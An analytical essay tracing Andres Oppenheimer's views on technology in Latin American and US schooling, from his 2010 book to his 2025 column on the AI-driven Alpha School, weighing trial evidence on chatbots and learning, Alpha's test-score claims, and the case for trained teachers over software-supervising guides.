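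He developed the argument in *¡Basta de historias!* (2010), roughly "Enough History!", which accuses the region's governments of celebrating dead heroes instead of fixing schools. Reyes Ruiz and Ramírez Meda explain in their review that he wants Latin Americans to adopt "constructive paranoia", or worrying habitually that other countries are doing better. He asks governments to enter students in international tests, recruit the best students as teachers and raise their pay as they continue training. He wants universities to accept foreign evaluators, offer joint degrees with foreign institutions and send more graduates abroad. He also wants technical schools for young people who will not go to university. Noriega Aguilar, Hernández Hernández and Angulo Arjona headed their review with the idea that education is too important to leave to governments.

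The 2010 book pays more attention to university finances than the 2018 chapter. Reyes Ruiz and Ramírez Meda cite its figures for Chile's public universities, which earned 65% of their income by selling services such as patents and research projects and received only 14% from the state. Selling research to companies differs from teaching adults, but Oppenheimer had at least considered who might pay.

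The classroom technology in their account of the book is the cheap, sturdy laptop that Uruguay and Peru were giving to primary school pupils. Oppenheimer defended these programmes for breaking the inertia in education, and thought they would work better if teachers learned to use the laptops in class. The account does not mention Salman Khan.

Khan has a much larger part in *¡Crear o morir!* (2014), published in English as *Innovate or Die*. According to PanAm Post's *Journalist Andres Oppenheimer Tells Latin America to Create or Die* (2015), Oppenheimer profiles him alongside Elon Musk and Richard Branson, and asks Latin Americans to celebrate scientists as they celebrate footballers and to teach children to innovate. In an excerpt, *Are 'flipped schools' wave of the future?*, he presents Khan's free lessons as a way to help the poor and to repair a basic fault in schooling, which is that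 schools give each topic a fixed time however well pupils understand it. A pupil who passes with 80% has missed a fifth of the material, but the class moves on anyway. After three such topics, the pupil has only about an even chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) of knowing everything needed for a problem that draws on all three. Khan would let each pupil replay the lesson and practise until they understand it.

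Khan's flipped classroom has a teacher on hand to help pupils who get stuck, which a typical MOOC lacks. Oppenheimer's 2014 book therefore describes a better use of online lessons than the mass courses he pointed to four years later. The difference may matter most to the weaker students whom Baum and McPherson studied.

### More graduates for the age of AI

By 2025, Oppenheimer had turned to Latin America's lag in artificial intelligence. In *The AI revolution is leaving Latin America behind*, he cites a study for the United Nations' economic commission for the region that found Latin America accounts for 6.3% of the world economy but only 1.6% of global investment in AI. Luis von Ahn, the Guatemalan-born founder of the language app Duolingo, told him that some countries were wasting their time investing in call centres, which are likely to vanish within five years.

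Raúl Katz, who co-wrote the study, told Oppenheimer that the main obstacle was companies' limited ability to adopt new technology, since more than 95% of the region's firms are small or medium-sized and lack the money or skilled staff. Katz called for technical institutes across each country that, unlike the school in Seoul, would help small businesses use AI, as similar institutes do in Germany and Japan. He also called for more college graduates. In the United States, 52% of people over 25 have a degree, compared with 22% in Brazil and Mexico.

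The call for more graduates is hard to reconcile with the claim that a degree is out of date the day a student receives it. The call makes more sense if a degree mainly prepares people to learn the next technology, which is also the best argument for lifelong study.

Much as he did in 2010, Oppenheimer wants Latin Americans to compare themselves with the countries ahead of them, and he wants education and technical training to serve the needs of industry. The technology he recommends has changed from laptops to videos, then to robots and AI. In 2010 and 2017 he praised countries that recruit their strongest graduates to teach, but his column on the AI lag doesn't mention schoolteachers.

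## A school without teachers, and Oppenheimer's later caution

Oppenheimer returned to the subject when he found a school that already worked much as he had predicted. His Miami Herald column of 18 September 2025, *AI-powered schools arrive in Florida. Revolution or risk for kids?*, is about Alpha School, a private American school network that had just opened in Miami. Software teaches the core subjects there in two hours a day. The school employs adults called guides instead of teachers. They supervise the software sessions and run workshops in public speaking, personal finance, coding and entrepreneurship. Oppenheimer is much less enthusiastic in the column than in the book, and he gives AI as the reason.

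### Two hours a day

Oppenheimer asked Tasha Arnold, the school's director, how children could learn mathematics and English in so little time. She answered that children can't concentrate on one subject for more than an hour or two anyway, and that they learn much faster when software fits each lesson to the child. He then asked whether students wouldn't copy from ChatGPT. Arnold said the school bans ChatGPT and all other chatbots, and that its own software keeps asking questions until the student gets the answers right. She added that Alpha ranks very high on standardized tests.

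MacKenzie Price, Alpha's co-founder, makes the case at more length in *The Future of School Is More Human, Not Less*. She compares TimeBack, the school's software, to Google Maps, where AI works out the route in the background and the driver sees only a blue line. TimeBack works out what a child has mastered and what is still shaky, then sets ordinary American curriculum material at the right level. Guides spend the day mentoring, motivating and coaching rather than lecturing or grading, and their job is very close to the one Oppenheimer's book describes. The change from teacher to guide hasn't meant low pay at Alpha, where guides earn at least $100,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026).

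Price relies heavily on an experiment that Benjamin Bloom published in 1984, in which students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class. A gain that large would move an average student to the 98th percentile. Later studies of tutoring found much smaller gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a pooled gain of 0.29 standard deviations from structured human tutoring, which would move the same student to about the 61st percentile. Software that matched a typical human tutor would be useful, but it would produce much smaller gains than Bloom reported.

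### Oppenheimer's objections

Oppenheimer reports that Alpha's tuition was $40,000 a year or more, and skeptics told him that its students' scores may be partly due to their wealthy, highly educated families. A newer campus in Miami Beach charges $65,000, according to the Miami Herald's *An AI school with $65K tuition*. Emiliana Vegas, a professor of education at Harvard, told him that Alpha's students are clearly very different from most children in public schools. Other experts thought the method might work for a child with two well-educated parents who help with schoolwork, but not for one who gets little help at home.

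Rebecca Winthrop, an education expert at the Brookings Institution, was more worried about how AI affects thinking. She said early evidence shows that young people who have AI think for them won't develop their own ability to learn. Alpha's ban on chatbots doesn't fully address her concern, because children who have access to ChatGPT outside school will probably use it. Oppenheimer also warns that learning with AI could make children more addicted to screens and harm their emotional well-being.

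Oppenheimer himself worries that even with human guides, an AI-driven school may spend too much time on job skills and too little on moral values, empathy and civility. He doesn't want schools to become "career boot camps" that turn out self-centred, robotic young people.

### What changed since the book

Oppenheimer writes that he has always been a big fan of technology in schools but has grown more cautious since AI arrived. He doesn't withdraw his forecast, and says Alpha or some version of it may well be the wave of the future. He still considers moral education central to schooling. He also still worries about children whose parents can't help them, which was his main reason for recommending the flipped classroom.

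In the book, he expected that software able to explain things tirelessly would help children learn, but he now fears that it may do their thinking for them. The technology had changed in the meantime. Professor Einstein could tell a child what is in a dumpling, while ChatGPT can also write the child's essays.

He is also less confident about the guides. The book gives the adults two jobs, helping children find a passion and helping them become good people, and assumes the two go together naturally. At Alpha, time for both has to come out of the same afternoon. Arnold told him that guides help children "find their passion" in the workshops, which is almost exactly what Diamandis wanted from a school. But Diamandis's plan also introduced young children to careers, and Oppenheimer now thinks a school can do too much of that. He doesn't mention that he once recommended the model he is criticising.

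The Miami Herald's list of his columns up to March 2026 contains no other piece on AI in schools. The closest is from November 2025, when he argued that TikTok is making people dumber and that books can save their brains.

### Right answers in practice, wrong answers in the test

Researchers have tested both Winthrop's worry and Arnold's answer to it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial in mathematics classes for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, others with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the rest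 without AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than those without AI.

These results support Arnold's ban on chatbots. They offer less support for software that keeps asking until a student answers correctly, because the group that got the most answers right during practice learned no more than the group that got the fewest right.

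A trial in Nigeria had a better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, describes a six-week after-school English programme in which first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot. The participants, who were chosen at random, scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students who weren't chosen on a test of English, AI and digital skills. On English alone, the gain was 0.23, which would take an average student to about the 59th percentile. But teachers guided the sessions, and the students got extra hours of study, so the result can't be credited to the software alone.

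Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers let some students use AI and barred the others from using it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100.

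Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students who mainly asked for explanations still had much of their advantage a week later, while those who had the AI write for them lost it. This fits Winthrop's warning, but only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people, used it solely to write for them. Those students also chose to use it that way, and may have been less interested in the subject from the start.

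Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which is far short of learning twice as fast. The evidence suggests that AI usually helps a little when students still have to do the thinking.

### Fifty-four essay writers

The MIT study that Oppenheimer cites is weaker evidence than any of these trials. He writes that it found chatbots likely to reduce students' cognitive skills. In the study, Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues had 54 people write essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own use of AI, the people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written.

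People unsurprisingly remember less of an essay they didn't fully write. To show lasting harm, the researchers needed to find that the same people wrote or thought worse once they no longer had ChatGPT. They reported lingering effects, but only 18 participants remained for that last session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also criticise the analysis of the brain recordings and find inconsistencies in how the team reported its results. In Contractor and Reyes's larger trial, students who had been allowed to use AI wrote somewhat better essays without it a week later.

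Oppenheimer could make his point better with the Turkish trial, which was much larger and tested schoolchildren on what they had learned. A study of secondary students in China also fits his concern. According to Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, students who used AI spent less time on homework and got better marks on it, but their exam results fell sharply. The drop was concentrated among students who seemed to be letting AI do the work.

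All these studies are about chatbots, but TimeBack is a different kind of program. Dan Goldhaber, an education researcher who saw Alpha's mathematics teaching, told Scientific American that it resembles established practice software such as IXL (*Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*). The magazine also cites a review of 28 studies of AI tutoring systems, covering nearly 5,000 school students. The systems generally helped, but had almost no advantage over simpler tutoring programs without AI. Adapting lessons to each child may therefore matter more than using AI to do it.

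Researchers could test whether children learn more from an AI tutor by randomly assigning students in ordinary schools to TimeBack or a teacher for a full year, with the same subjects and hours. Some months later, both groups would take a test without AI that included unfamiliar kinds of problems. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found very little evidence on what students retain over time or can apply to new situations.

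### Alpha's scores

Alpha's principal gave the school's test data to two chatbots, Gemini and Claude, and asked them to compare Alpha with elite private schools. In *Alpha's Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here's What the Data Actually Says*, the school published their enthusiastic replies, which placed Alpha far above the national average in nearly every grade. But high scores don't show how much of the students' ability came from the school. In *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, Daniel (2026) reports that Justin Reich, who studies teaching at MIT, said Alpha should compare its students with those at other elite private schools.

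Alpha's claim that students learn at least twice as fast should be more informative, since it concerns progress. Piper (2026) explains in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* that if the typical third grader with a certain reading score gains 7 points between autumn and winter, an Alpha student who gains 14 has "2x growth". That comparison is meaningful, but a ninth grader who already reads very well is expected to gain only 0.23 points in a year, so a gain of 2 points, which could easily be luck, counts as almost ninefold growth. Alpha also offers students large prizes for good results, which can raise their effort on test day.

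Even by this generous measure, only 42% of students met the goal of double growth in both mathematics and reading. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) summarises the internal data behind this figure, which the New York Times obtained. A student can miss the goal and still learn more than at another school, because the goal is twice ordinary growth. The results for students at or below the national midpoint in mathematics are more troubling. Only 37% of them met the target in that subject, compared with about half of all Alpha students from kindergarten to eighth grade. They made up only about a fifth of the students at Alpha's private schools, but they most resemble children elsewhere.

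Arizona offers a way to see the method without the tuition. Unbound Academy is a free online charter school, which means that it receives public money but operates independently. It uses Alpha's platform and can't select its students as Alpha does. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, who has ties to the education company Amplify, set the school's targets beside the results of its first year:

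| Share of students proficient | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level the school assumed | 40% | 34% |
| First-year target | 65% | 60% |
| First-year result | 28% | 10% |
| Arizona average | 42% | 34% |

The students may have arrived further behind than the school assumed, and a first year is often difficult. The school is online, so it is a better test of the software than of guides who spend all day with children. Still, the founders set the targets themselves and said the results of their affiliated schools showed that the targets were achievable.

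Alpha also worked with Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin. An Alpha leader told state officials that 50% to 60% of students there had begun to pass their exams. The Texas Tribune's *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (2026), published with ProPublica, compares this claim with the state's figures. The share of students who passed at the lowest level rose from 19% to 21%, and the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. The school was already in serious trouble, so these results can't prove that the software did harm, but they contradict Alpha's claim.

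### Guides or trained teachers

Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, gives the best argument for doing without trained teachers. He told Scientific American that the quality of teaching varies enormously, often more within a school than between schools, and that nobody can reproduce a good teacher in every classroom. A company can improve its software everywhere at once. If a child has a poor mathematics teacher, or none, the software should be compared with what that child has now, not with an excellent lesson.

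But a company can also spread its mistakes to all its schools at once. According to Arshad, former employees told the news site 404 Media that Alpha's AI had produced faulty lesson plans. A trained teacher who noticed a wrong explanation could correct it before the class practised it, while a guide without that training might only encourage the students to keep trying.

Officials had similar doubts when Alpha applied to open publicly funded charter schools. By spring 2026 it had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed. The Texas Tribune reported that a Utah official feared the instructors would act more like life coaches than teachers. Gerald LeTendre, who studies education policy at Pennsylvania State University, told Axios that AI tutoring can help but that children also need close contact with a highly qualified teacher.

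Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions, published a longer defence of the profession in 2026. Doucet (2026), in *La enseñanza, la IA, y el fundamento humano de la educación* (roughly, "Teaching, AI and the human foundation of education"), describes teaching as expert judgement under uncertainty, such as deciding when to explain, when to let students explore and when to hold back. Because AI can produce finished work, that work is no longer good proof of learning, so teachers also need to watch students work and talk with them.

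Doucet and Price both appeal to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can't yet do alone but can do with help. Price says that a teacher with 25 students can't keep each of them in that zone, whereas software can. Doucet says the help has to come from a person who can see how the child is responding at that moment. Price is probably right that software can choose the next exercise for 25 children at once, but Doucet has the better case when a child is stuck for a reason that doesn't show in the answers. The federation has an obvious interest in protecting its members' jobs, and Doucet's paper is an argument rather than a test of guides against teachers. But it identifies what a guide would need to know to replace a teacher.

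The public schools of Miami-Dade County, where Oppenheimer is based, have kept their teachers and introduced chatbots, which Alpha bans. The district blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but by spring 2025 it had trained more than 1,000 educators to use AI and was introducing Google's Gemini to over 105,000 high school students, according to WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future*. In one class, students who had already studied John F. Kennedy asked the chatbot to imitate him, then judged how accurate the imitation was. An English teacher, Maria Chirino, had students ask Gemini for feedback on a paragraph about fate and free will. Gemini gave one girl's paragraph a perfect score and found no major errors. Chirino then graded the paragraphs herself and planned to review the chatbot's assessments.

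These lessons depend on someone who knows enough about Kennedy or writing to judge what the chatbot produces. They don't show that students learn more, and according to the same article, the research organisation RAND thinks it unlikely that such tools are producing measurable improvements. The district has about 17,000 teachers, so most had not yet had the training.

A fair test of guides would change only the adult. Researchers could randomly assign public school classes to a guide or a trained teacher, with equal pay and the same two hours on TimeBack. They would need enough children who start behind, have disabilities or are still learning English to report results for each group separately. They would also have to track how the children treat one another, which Oppenheimer fears a school like Alpha will neglect. Houston is already trying Alpha's software in two public schools, where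 the superintendent says students have spent more time on it than planned and less on other activities.
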